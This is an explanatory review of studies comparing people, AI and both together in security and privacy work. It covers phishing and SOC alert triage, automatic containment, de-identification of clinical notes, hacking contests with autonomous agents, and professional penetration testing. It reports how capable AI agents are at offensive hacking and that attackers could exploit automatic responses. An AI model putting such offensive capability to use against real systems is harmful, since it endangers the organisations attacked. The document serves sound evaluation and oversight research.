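| Analysts see its verdicts and review everything | 81% | 16% |

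Analysts who reviewed the flagged emails mistook 12% of the real phishing for safe email and cleared fewer than half of the false alarms. Having analysts review every email caught slightly more phishing than the agent did alone, but produced three times as many false alarms.

The main argument for Microsoft's arrangement is that it saves analysts time. Without the planted errors, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as those without it. About 83% of that gain came from not having to read the emails the agent had closed.

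Bono found that the agent's "malicious" verdicts had little influence on analysts, who called those emails malicious about as often as analysts without the agent did. "Not malicious" verdicts had more influence: analysts who saw them missed 46% of the phishing emails that the agent had supposedly passed, while analysts without the agent missed only 17% of the same kind. This is automation bias, and Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails that the agent considers harmless has little benefit. Alternatively, analysts could check a sample of those emails without seeing the verdict. They would raise many false alarms, but the organisation would learn what the agent was missing.

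The planted errors probably make people look better at correcting the agent than they would be in practice. Bono made the "missed" emails from ordinary phishing that the agent had recognised, so analysts found them no harder than the rest. An email that really fools the agent may fool an analyst too. The agent's perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because the collection contained only 11 phishing emails.

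### Tests of AI alone on security alerts

Network alerts usually take more investigation than reported emails, and how well an AI handles them depends heavily on its set-up. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack. They gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, the agent searched the logs, then dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

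GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts when set up in five common ways. The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. One of them dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30% when at least one search found something. Having the model review its own decisions made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

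Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents using the same model. An investigator proposes a verdict, and a challenger reviews the verdict and the evidence without seeing the investigator's reasoning. A judge decides between them or asks for more evidence, and needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. The judge corrected 31 proposed verdicts and did not change any correct ones to wrong ones. Another AI can thus provide the second review expected from joint oversight, provided that it does not see the first one's reasoning.

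The 3.1% should be read with some caution because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and no others would have missed only 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means the test provides little evidence about attacks that resemble normal traffic.

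Attacks were also far more common in the study than in ordinary work. The system escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. At that rate, in a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real, analysts would read about 120 false alarms for each real alert. Tsegai and colleagues did not ask analysts to sort the same alerts, so the study does not show whether people would have done better, alone or with the AI.

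Newer models have scored well on smaller tests, but high accuracy can hide the most serious errors. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 34 of 35 alerts correctly (97.1%). Only five of the alerts were real threats, and its one error was missing one of these. The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described worrying less about false alarms and more about attacks that are missed because staff rely too heavily on AI.

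### How many alerts a person should review

A SOC that cannot review every alert must decide how many to leave to the AI. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models this choice. Three AI-assisted detectors raise alerts, and analysts review a random share *c* of them. Analysts can dismiss the alerts they review, and the system acts automatically on every alert they don't. The AI acts alone when *c* is zero, and the AI and the analyst must agree when *c* is one.

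Let *D* be the share of attacks that the detectors flag, and *h* the share of real attacks that an analyst recognises on review. Attacks in the unreviewed part all count as detected, and those in the reviewed part count only if the analyst recognises them. The share detected is therefore

*D*(1 − *c*) + *Dch* = *D*(1 − *c*(1 − *h*)).

The model sets *D* at 0.984 and *h* at 0.90. It also assumes that analysts let only 5% of false alarms stand.

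| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.143 |
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

The formula reproduces the published detection figures to within about 0.001, a difference that rounding can explain. Detection falls because analysts wrongly dismiss one in ten of the real attacks they review. They dismiss about 1% of all attacks when they review 12% of cases, and about 10% when they review every case. The share of attacks missed rises from 2.9% to 11.5%, while false alarms fall almost twentyfold.

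These results come from a model with invented settings, not from measurements in a security operations center. Review always lowers detection in this model because the analysts never see the attacks that the detectors missed.

Whether full review is worthwhile depends on staff time and on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms do. The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks, or 200 in 10,000. Across those 10,000 events, full review would miss about 17 more attacks than 12% review but prevent about 1,170 false alarms. Leaving staff time aside, full review is better if a missed attack does less harm than about 68 false alarms. The simulation in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) had no human participants and counted a missed attack as ten false alarms, a ratio that would favour full review. An organisation holding medical records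 might reasonably choose a ratio in the hundreds, which would favour the AI alone.

Microsoft's phishing trial suggests that the model overstates how well analysts clear false alarms, although the trial tested phishing emails rather than network alerts. Its analysts confirmed 88% of the real phishing that the agent flagged, close to the model's setting of 90%, but they let 54% of the planted false alarms stand, compared with 5% in the model. With the trial's two figures, full review would reduce false alarms only from 0.143 to 0.077, and would be worthwhile only if a missed attack were less than about 27 times as harmful as a false alarm.

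Detection and false alarms both change linearly as *c* increases, so with fixed costs the best choice is either no review or as much as the staff can manage. The formulas therefore don't support Aljumaily and colleagues' conclusion that the best share to review lies somewhere between none and all. A middle value could be best if analysts became less accurate as their workload grew, a possibility the paper leaves for future work. Aljumaily and colleagues also note that choosing alerts by priority would generally give better results than choosing at random.

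### When an attack moves faster than the analyst

The model ignores time, so it counts an attack as detected even if the analyst recognises it after the data is gone. One of the Swiss security experts noted that ransomware sometimes breaks out within an hour. The three main users of the companion at the university SOC typically took 8 to 21 minutes per alert after opening it, and some alerts stayed open for days. An AI that immediately disconnects an infected machine can prevent harm that even a perfectly accurate analyst would catch too late. None of the experiments above tested this, so the case for automatic containment rests on reasoning and on experience such as the Swiss expert's.

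The argument for automatic disconnection is strongest when waiting is much more harmful than disconnecting a machine by mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir give a threshold for passing an alert to a person, and the same reasoning applies to disconnecting a machine. If *F* is the harm of disconnecting a healthy machine and *W* is the extra harm of waiting during a real attack, the AI should act when the probability that the alert is real exceeds *F*/(*F* + *W*). If waiting is ten times as harmful, the threshold is about 9%. In Aljumaily's model, about 12% of flagged events are real attacks, which is enough to justify automatic action at that ratio. Where only one alert in 10,000 is real, the AI would need much stronger evidence than the alert itself.

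The threshold also depends on the machine. Disconnecting a receptionist's laptop for 20 minutes is a nuisance, but disconnecting a hospital's records server could delay treatment. An attacker might provoke the system into disconnecting important machines. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit automatic responses, which would call for more human review than their model suggests. A hospital could reasonably let an AI disconnect laptops on strong evidence but require human approval for servers, as long as somebody is available at night to give it.

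An analyst can review the disconnection afterwards and reverse it. Isolating the machine first gives the analyst more time, but they can still make mistakes. If analysts wrongly dismiss 10% of real attacks, they will also reconnect 10% of the machines that the AI was right to isolate, unless the extra time makes them more accurate.

The need for speed justifies letting an AI block things automatically, but not letting it close alerts automatically. Closing a harmless alert an hour late does little harm, whereas closing a real one leaves the attacker free to continue. Microsoft's agent closes emails by itself to save analysts' time. That may be a good enough reason, depending on how many real phishing emails the agent closes by mistake. An organisation can find that out only by having people check some of the emails it closed.

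## Removing personal details from medical and other records

Before a hospital shares patient notes with researchers, it has to remove whatever could identify the patients, a process called de-identification. Like sorting alerts, this involves many small decisions, in this case about which words to remove. Mistakes are harder to correct than in alert sorting, where an analyst can reopen an alert, because the hospital cannot recall a name once others have downloaded the notes.

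US health privacy rules, called HIPAA, list 18 kinds of identifier. The list includes names, phone numbers, record numbers, exact dates and ages over 89, and ends with a catch-all for any other detail unique to one person. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, give the example "John London complains of chest pain that started on January 1st 2012". De-identification replaces the name with one label and the date with another. The software has to recognise that London is a surname here, not a city.

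### Rules, trained taggers and language models

The oldest tools use rules. They look for patterns, such as the digits of a phone number, and check words against lists of names and places. People can read the rules and predict the result, but checking a word against a list doesn't show whether "London" is a surname or a city.

A trained tagger learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Hartman and colleagues' system splits a note into words and represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. It adds information from the surrounding words, then estimates the probability that each word belongs to a name, a date, some other identifier or none of these. Finally, it picks the sequence of labels that fits together best. Developers can set the system to remove words even when it is fairly unsure that they are identifiers.

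A language model works from written instructions and returns either the note with the identifiers replaced or a list of words to remove. Staff can change what it looks for by editing the instructions, without retraining it.

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, measured these methods on intensive-care nursing notes containing 844 realistic but fake identifiers:

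| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Trained tagger | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Tagger and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The last row shows the result of removing everything that either the tagger or the language model marks. Together they missed 1.3% of identifiers, compared with about 0.6% if their misses were independent, so some identifiers were hard for both. The identifiers that only the tagger caught were mainly place names, and it also raised many false alarms.

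Burkin's tool returns no output if one of its detectors crashes. Otherwise, a crash would look the same as a note with no personal details to remove.

### One missed name against many lost words

An identifier left in a note can expose a patient, while a needless removal usually deprives a researcher of only one word. Even a low miss rate can leave identifiers in many notes, because a note can contain dozens. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards…*, studied 100 notes on children with cancer, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers, or about 53 per note. If software found 99% of them and its misses were independent, only 0.99⁵³ of the notes, or 59%, would have none of them left.

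Most of the missed identifiers would be dates, which made up 72% of all identifiers. Names made up 22%, or about 12 per note, so roughly one note in nine would still contain the name of a patient, relative or member of staff. A single recall figure combines dates and names, so a tool can score well by finding dates even if it misses many names.

Some tools replace identifiers with realistic fakes instead of blanking them out. This reduces the harm when a tool misses a real name, because a reader can't easily tell it from the fake ones.

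Removing words that aren't personal details also does damage. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) used a rule-based tool, Philter, that removed "Ahmed" where it referred to a glaucoma operation. They also describe a collection of hospital notes from which software had removed every mention of Candida as if it were a person's name. Candida is a common cause of fungal eye infections, so the removals could have spoiled a search for such infections in those notes.

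### Errors that need context

Hartman and colleagues trained and tested a tagger on notes from diabetic patients. It missed 116 of 15,201 identifiers and wrongly marked about 2,500 other items as identifiers. Fourteen of the misses were in the name category. Nine of these were names that are also ordinary words, as in "saw Guy in PT", where Guy is a person and PT is physical therapy. Most of the other five were initials. The tagger also mistakenly removed "Foley" from "Foley catheter". A person who knows hospital language would get most of these right from the sentence alone.

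Other errors needed only local knowledge to correct. When Hartman and colleagues ran the same tagger on nursing notes from another collection, it missed 441 identifiers, 272 of which were locations, mostly ward abbreviations such as MICU. A second tagger missed 577 record numbers at the top of radiology notes, and a simple rule then fixed the problem. A reader who notices such a pattern can correct every note at once, which is a better use of their time than correcting each one separately.

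Chen and colleagues tested whether people could catch identifiers that software had missed. They added their own institution's names to Philter's list of words to remove, then ran it on one note from each of 480 glaucoma patients. Two ophthalmologists then read all the notes and found ten remaining identifiers. Seven were names of private clinics, two were dates with a typing error such as a doubled slash, and one was an address. The doctors removed all ten but did not restore the words that Philter had removed needlessly, which averaged 6.3 per note, or about 3,000 in all.

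Philter and the doctors together removed ten more identifiers than Philter alone. Nobody measured what the doctors would have found without Philter, or looked for identifiers that both missed.

People can read every note in a set of 480, but not in a set of millions. The University of California, San Francisco has used Philter to give more than 600 researchers access to over 130 million notes, as Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) recount in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*. At a minute per note, one person would need more than 1,000 working years to check them all. An outside audit found no remaining identifiers other than dates, and estimated that altered dates left fewer than 0.025% of the 2.75 million patients at risk, which is still up to about 700 people.

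An audit that reads only a sample of notes cannot rule out identifiers in the rest. If an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen notes and finds no identifiers, the share of notes that still contain one could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean notes, the share could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 130,000 notes in a collection of 130 million.

### Identifiers that people and software both missed

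The notes that Palacios and colleagues studied came from Texas Children's Hospital and contained many local identifiers, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. Three trained annotators marked the notes and took doubtful cases to a cancer specialist and regulatory staff. Their markings became the answer key, or gold standard, for testing 12 systems. These were some of the results:

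| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| Pattern rules with a general-purpose tagger | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| TiDE, a tool from Stanford | 75.9% | About 80% |
| OpenMed, a medical tagger | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | About 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |

The last three are language models. They found far more personal details than the older tools, but their false alarms ranged widely, from 679 for Sonnet to 2,264 for DeepSeek. The general-purpose tagger, used with pattern rules, mistook drugs and diagnoses for names and produced 7,832 false alarms. TiDE ran without its usual list of each patient's details. The researchers could supply that list for a second set of 49 neurology notes, but adding it made little difference to recall. The best language model's lead over TiDE was much smaller on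 those notes, with an F1 of 0.894 against 0.866.

Local identifiers accounted for 61 of Sonnet's 211 misses. When Palacios and colleagues listed the main kinds of local identifier in Sonnet's instructions, it found 48 of the 61. They wrote those instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so the gain could be smaller on new notes.

The language models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these apparent false alarms in context and confirmed that all 49 were real identifiers. They covered 22 local terms. Marking those terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes with the most disagreement added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 already in the key. The annotators had therefore missed at least 13% of the identifiers in those notes, even though their training covered local ones. The share is probably lower in the other 90 notes, because they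 had less disagreement.

With its ordinary instructions, Sonnet had missed almost all of the 227 identifiers that the annotators missed. Its recall on the ten notes was 97.2% against the old key and 84.7% against the corrected one, which works out to about 1,490 identifiers found in both cases. A second reading by either the annotators or the model would probably have missed the same identifiers again. When the instructions named the local terms, the model's recall against the corrected key rose to 98.0%.

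### Scores measured against a faulty key

When an answer key omits an identifier, a system that finds it is marked as raising a false alarm, so its precision looks too low. A system that misses the identifier is not penalized, so its recall can look too high.

Suppose the key contains a share *k* of all real identifiers. If a system finds a share *r* of those in the key and *s* of those missing from it, its true recall is

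*kr* + (1 − *k*)*s*.

In the ten Texas notes, *k* was 0.871 and *r* was 0.972. Since *s* was close to zero, true recall was about 0.847. Even this is an upper estimate, because the corrected key added only the 22 terms that the models had found.

The gaps also changed which instructions looked best. Sonnet had its highest F1 with the ordinary instructions when scored against the old key, but those instructions did worst against the corrected one. A hospital relying on the old key would have chosen the ordinary instructions, which left the hospital's name in the notes.

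Comparisons between people and AI are especially vulnerable to errors in the answer key, because people write it. Hartman and colleagues cite an average human recall of 81%. Hellemans and colleagues measured recall on 300 Dutch hospital notes and found 98.8% and 98.5% for two annotators and 98.9% for their own tagger. The tagger removed 0.24% of the text that should have stayed, compared with 0.17% and 0.36% for the annotators. But the two annotators had produced the answer key by settling the differences between their own markings, so anything both had missed could not count against them. Hellemans and colleagues therefore say the result does not show that the tagger equals or outperforms physicians. The tagger's recall fell to 87.0% on notes from a general practice, which is a stronger reason for caution than the comparison with people.

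Two people who read the same notes independently can estimate how much they both missed. Say the first marks *A* identifiers, the second marks *B*, and *M* of these are the same. The second reader found *M*/*A* of what the first found, and if the two are independent, should have found the same share of what the first missed. The number that both missed is then about

(*A* − *M*)(*B* − *M*)/*M*.

In *Morpheus* (2026), a test on 500 Greek clinical notes, two reviewers' corrected sets contained 7,966 and 7,943 identifiers, of which 7,939 were identical. The formula gives 27 × 4 / 7,939, or practically none missed by both. But the reviewers corrected the same draft instead of working from blank notes, so both could overlook an identifier missing from the draft, and the formula would still give a figure near zero. All 31 of their disagreements were identifiers that only one reviewer had marked,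 so omissions were the kind of error these reviewers made.

### Harmless details that identify someone together

Removing every name and date may still leave a patient identifiable. Suppose a hospital treats 50,000 people a year and 100 of them (one in 500) have a particular rare disease. If one patient in 50 arrived in a given week, only about two of those 100 did, and knowing the ward might identify the patient. Palacios and colleagues cite a real case in Washington State, where hospital records omitted names and addresses but gave the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending doctor. The researcher Latanya Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

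Interviews raise the same problem, since a phrase like "the only woman who is an IT manager in our department" points to one person. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) compared manual review with two small language models, Phi and LLaMA, on ten transcripts from each of two workplace studies. Manual review was the most precise, at above 98%, but missed many indirect clues. Phi found 91.3% of sensitive details in the first study and 93.5% in the second, with precision of 96.6% and 95.1%. In the second study, however, LLaMA missed more than either Phi or manual review.

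The team also had to decide what to do with each detail, because deleting all of them would ruin an interview. They replaced names with labels and made other details vaguer. For example, a manager of 15 people in Jaffna became the manager of a "medium-sized team" in northern Sri Lanka. They also rewrote some passages. A person "leading the LLM compliance training" became "the training lead on responsible AI use", though colleagues could probably still recognise the person. Adeseye and colleagues recommend combining human insight with language models, but they did not measure how well the two perform together.

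*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) is a test containing 5,000 invented messages, each with a list of facts that the sender wants to hide. It focuses on details that can reveal such a fact when combined. In one example, a guest asks a host for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and meals with the carbohydrate content listed. None of these requests mentions diabetes, but together they suggest it.

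The researchers tested whether a combination of details was revealing by having a language model guess the hidden fact. The strength of a detail or group of details is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the model's confidence in the right answer and *c* is the confidence expected from chance alone. Strength is 0 at chance and 1 at certainty. A combination counts as revealing if its strength is at least 0.50 and each detail alone is below 0.45. For a fact with two possible values, the group must make the model at least 75% sure, while a single detail may make it up to 72% sure, so some groups may reveal little more than their strongest detail. The definition also favours AI reviewers because it counts what a language model can infer, though that is still a reasonable standard if the people trying to identify someone would use a language model too.

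### Correcting the AI's draft or reading first

*QuasiLeak-Bench* directly compares people, AI and the two together. Four reviewers each submitted answers for 50 messages without help, then saw the groups of clues proposed by Claude Opus 5 and could revise their answers. On the benchmark's 100-point score, which rewards finding complete groups and penalises false alarms, the reviewers got 23.0 unaided and 53.7 after revising with the AI's proposals, while the AI alone got 60.1.

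The messages contained 126 groups that should have been flagged. The published counts also allow an estimate for two arrangements that the study did not test:

| Arrangement | Groups found |
|---|---|
| People unaided | 45 |
| AI alone | 94 |
| People revise after seeing the AI's proposals | 82 |
| People may add to the AI's proposals but not delete | About 96 |
| Everything that either found independently | 94 to 98 |

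After seeing the AI's proposals, the reviewers lost 14 of the 94 groups it had found and recovered only two of the 32 it had missed. They removed some irrelevant text, but often removed useful clues with it. Most of the harm came from letting people overrule the AI's correct findings. If the reviewers had only been able to add to those findings, and had otherwise behaved the same way, they would have found slightly more than the AI alone.

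Combining the reviewers' unaided answers with the AI's would have helped little more. It would have added at most four groups that the AI had missed, and it would have kept the false alarms from both sets. The reviewers had created the benchmark and knew exactly what kind of clue to look for, so ordinary staff would probably not do much better.

People also failed to improve on the software in an older study of government records. British departments must check documents for sensitive content before sending them to the public archive. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis asked eight people with a background in politics or international relations to look for personal information and material that could harm foreign relations. Each person read 20 documents without help, 20 with a simulated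 classifier that was fairly accurate and 20 with one that was perfect. Five documents in each batch were sensitive. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sensitive documents caught and the share of harmless ones passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Who decided | Sensitive documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 32.5% | 31.7% | 0.50 |
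| Fairly accurate classifier alone | 60% | 20% | 0.70 |
| People with that classifier | 57.5% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Perfect classifier alone | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| People with the perfect classifier | 85% | 22.5% | 0.80 |

People were more accurate with either classifier than without one, which is augmentation, but they never did better than the classifier alone. They also worked faster, reading 260 words a minute with the fairly accurate classifier and 151 without one. Many reviewers would welcome the extra speed.

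"Perfect" here means that the classifier always matched the verdict of one government expert, and experts often disagree about sensitivity. In earlier work by McDonald and colleagues, two experts judging the same 150 documents agreed only moderately, at 0.55 where 1 is complete agreement. The eight participants also agreed moderately with one another when working alone, at 0.41, although they matched the expert verdicts no better than guessing would. Random guessing would not produce that much agreement among them. They may have shared an idea of what was sensitive that differed from the experts', in which case some of their disagreements with the perfect classifier were differences of opinion.

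These two studies are small, but they suggest giving people a narrower role than the final say over everything. If a missed identifier is much worse than a lost word, reviewers should be able to add removals on their own but need a second opinion to restore text. The ophthalmologists who checked Philter's output did something similar, as they only added removals. A ban on restoring text would keep all of the AI's needless removals, which is a drawback where those matter more.

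A second AI reading is cheaper than a second human reading, but it has the same weakness if the first and second readers lack the same information. Palacios and colleagues tested 14 arrangements with several passes or several models, and none had a higher F1 than one pass with good instructions. When Burkin had a language model check the identifiers it had found, the model discarded about a quarter of the real ones, and precision rose by only 3.3 points.

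The expert in the Texas study did something more useful by judging only the items on which the annotators and the AI disagreed. By ruling on 49 items, the expert exposed 227 omissions in ten notes. A hospital could have people and an AI mark a sample of notes separately, ask an expert to settle the differences, and add any newly found local terms to the instructions for the remaining notes. The people would need to mark their sample before seeing the AI's version, or the hospital would lose the disagreements it was looking for.

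## Hacking contests with assisted teams and autonomous agents

Answer keys for de-identification have gaps because people write them, a problem that hacking contests mostly avoid. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), the organisers hide a secret piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program, website or file. Contestants exploit the flaw to recover the flag, then submit it to the contest's server, which checks it. Everyone gets the same problems, and if the problems are new, neither a person nor a language model can have seen a published solution. It is then simple to compare how many problems people, AI and the two together solve.

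Hacking contests resemble penetration testing, in which a company pays testers to find flaws in its systems before an attacker does, more than they resemble guarding data day to day. Contestants know that a flaw exists, whereas an analyst doesn't know whether today's alerts include a real attack. Submitting a wrong flag usually only wastes time. There is often no opponent either. For example, the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

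Contests are also unusually favorable to joint work, because a teammate cannot undo a flag that the server has accepted, whereas someone reviewing an AI's decisions can overturn correct ones. If a person takes over only the problems an AI has failed, every extra solution is a gain over the AI alone, and nobody has to decide whether the person or the AI is right.

### A university contest with 17 new problems

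*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour contest held by researchers at IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, with 17 new problems worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. They could use a chat assistant that offered three Claude models, and 38 of them had conversations with it totaling 2,299 messages.

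The researchers also tested four autonomous agents on the same problems. They ran each agent with the same three models, making 12 combinations. An agent received the problem's description and files, then ran commands and chose its next steps by itself. It had up to three attempts per problem, each with a spending limit.

The best combination, a proprietary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points for about $96 in model fees. Only one human team did better. The agent reached that score in about four hours of running time, although its average time per problem implies a total of nearly 15 hours when failures are included.

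That was the best of 12 combinations, and the worst solved a single problem. The published solve rates imply that the average combination solved 5.6 problems and the average human team 4.3. Averaging those rates within each category gives:

| Kind of problem | Solved by human teams | Solved by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (3 problems) | 47% | 50% |
| Forensics (4) | 33% | 44% |
| Reverse engineering (3) | 20% | 17% |
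| Web (2) | 7% | 21% |
| Other (5) | 17% | 28% |

People did better only at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Tang and colleagues report a gap of 10.47 points, but that is the sum over three problems, so the average gap is about 3.5 points per problem.

In the contest, a good agent outscored nearly all the human teams, many of which had AI help. The results don't show how much that help improved the teams' scores, because the researchers did not compare teams with and without the assistant, and the human teams included contestants who had not joined the study.

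### Why the assisted teams lagged

The agents used models that the participants also had, so weak models can't explain the gap. Tang and colleagues mostly attribute the gap to how participants used the models.

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach in practice was to paste in the whole problem with an instruction such as "solve this". These prompts often left out information needed to solve the problem, such as error messages or what the person had already noticed. One high-scoring team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, while a lower-scoring team pasted in command output with much less explanation.

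Participants with more AI experience used deliberate prompting techniques, such as working through a problem in steps, more often than those with less (66% against 23%). They also succeeded at more of the tasks with a clear outcome (62% against 27%).

When an answer was wrong, the weakest teams often asked for another. After 23% of their requests to solve a whole problem, they made the same request again, usually without adding any information. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine.

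Time pressure also affected how closely people checked the AI's suggestions. Most participants had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but during the contest they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the participant sending back its output was 23 seconds. A person who only copies text between the AI and the computer adds delay without adding judgement, since an agent can run the command itself.

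The stronger teams gave the AI whole problems early on, presumably to collect the easy points, and later broke the harder problems into smaller tasks. Weaker teams tended to start with specific questions and gradually shift to asking it, "What should I try next?"

The agents' better prompts are a plausible explanation for the gap, but so are their better tools, which let them run commands directly and make fresh attempts. The researchers also measured AI expertise by how many security problems a person said they had solved with AI, which partly measures skill at security.

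### Sparse human steering

Tang and colleagues propose "pair hacking", in which the agent does most of the hacking while a person watches and occasionally steps in. The developers of the best agent tried this on the five problems the agent had failed. Together they solved two of them, raising the score to 5,700 points, higher than any human team's.

In one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the code instead. They also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested searching the code more widely. SC Media reports a similar weakness from a study of web hacking, in which agents kept repeating a failed method while people changed approach sooner.

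The higher score is encouraging, but it came from a single agent helped by its own developers, who knew how it worked. Nobody measured how those developers would have done alone, or gave the agent another unaided attempt at the five problems. Some of the help only made up for limits of the test machine, which a better set-up would have removed.

The human teams' results suggest that people could have added little to what the agent achieved. The solve rates imply that there were about 43 teams, and that only two of the five problems the agent failed were solved by any team, each by just one. Pooling the agent's and all the teams' solutions would have raised the agent's total from 12 problems to 14. A person can still help an agent with a problem that neither could solve alone, as may have happened in pair hacking, but finding the right person for each problem would be hard.

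### What Hack The Box meant by an "AI team"

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* covers NeuroGrid, a much larger contest that the company held over 72 hours in November 2025. It had 36 problems and drew 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams. Of these, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one problem.

The contest compared people working without AI to "AI teams", which were people using agents. Hack The Box did not measure how much these people directed their agents, so some may have left an agent to work alone while others supervised it closely.

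Of the 120 AI teams, 87 solved at least one problem, as did 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Overall, AI teams solved 27% of problems, about 1.7 times the 16% that human-only teams solved. The company's headline figure of 3.2 times is an average of the ratios for each problem, so a problem that 5% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams solved counts as a fivefold advantage.

The best human-only team solved all 36 problems and the best AI team solved 32. There were eight times as many human-only teams, so an exceptional one was more likely to appear among them, and the result doesn't show that the best people are better than the best people with AI. The company's ratio falls to 1.69 when the top 5% of each group are compared, but that comparison includes only about six AI teams.

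Hack The Box sells training for security staff and AI agents, and the report recommends that companies invest in both. The contest had no group of agents working without people, so it could not support the report's claim that "human-AI hybrid models win." Teams also chose their own groups, so the groups may have differed in skill.

AI agents were more common in Hack The Box's 2026 contest, where 17 of the top 25 teams used them, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the company's caution that the data do not show that AI caused the better results. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents.

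### Novices gain more than experts

An experiment on reverse engineering gives better evidence about skill because each participant analysed one program with a language model's help and another without it. Researchers from Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French research centre EURECOM recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 novices.

With the model, novices understood programs about 98% faster and matched the experts' speed. Experts had no significant overall gain. They recognised standard algorithms two to three times faster, but often spent the time saved on the unusual parts of the program.

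In about 20% of sessions, participants pursued a false lead from the model, such as a flaw that did not exist, and took up to twice as long because of it. The feature for finding vulnerabilities was the only one associated with poorer understanding, and experts were among those it misled most. Expertise may therefore protect less than hoped against confident but wrong advice in a real security review.

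People with the model also recorded 66% more names and comments in the code. Only those they wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, perhaps because choosing a name requires working out what the code does. *Decompiling the Synergy* had no AI-alone condition, so it found augmentation for novices but could not test for synergy.

A randomised trial by the research organisation RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. Half of the 157 participants had access to 2025 chatbots. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences could have been due to chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

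Both studies suggest that AI helps novices more, but the university contest shows that novices need to know how to ask it for help. In that contest, 85% of participants who knew little about either security or AI solved at most one problem, while 64% of those who knew little about security but had plenty of experience with AI reached a middling or high score. One complete beginner solved several problems by asking the assistant to explain what they did not understand, then using the explanations in later requests.

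### Professional testers on a live network

Contest problems are tidier than real systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines, where nobody had planted the flaws. Each professional worked for up to ten hours and was scored on the severity and technical difficulty of the flaws they reported. The new agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models and a separate step that checks findings before submitting them.

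| Tester | Score | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex, an OpenAI agent, with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |

The version of ARTEMIS that uses several models came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional tester. The often-quoted figure of $18 an hour is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh out of 15.

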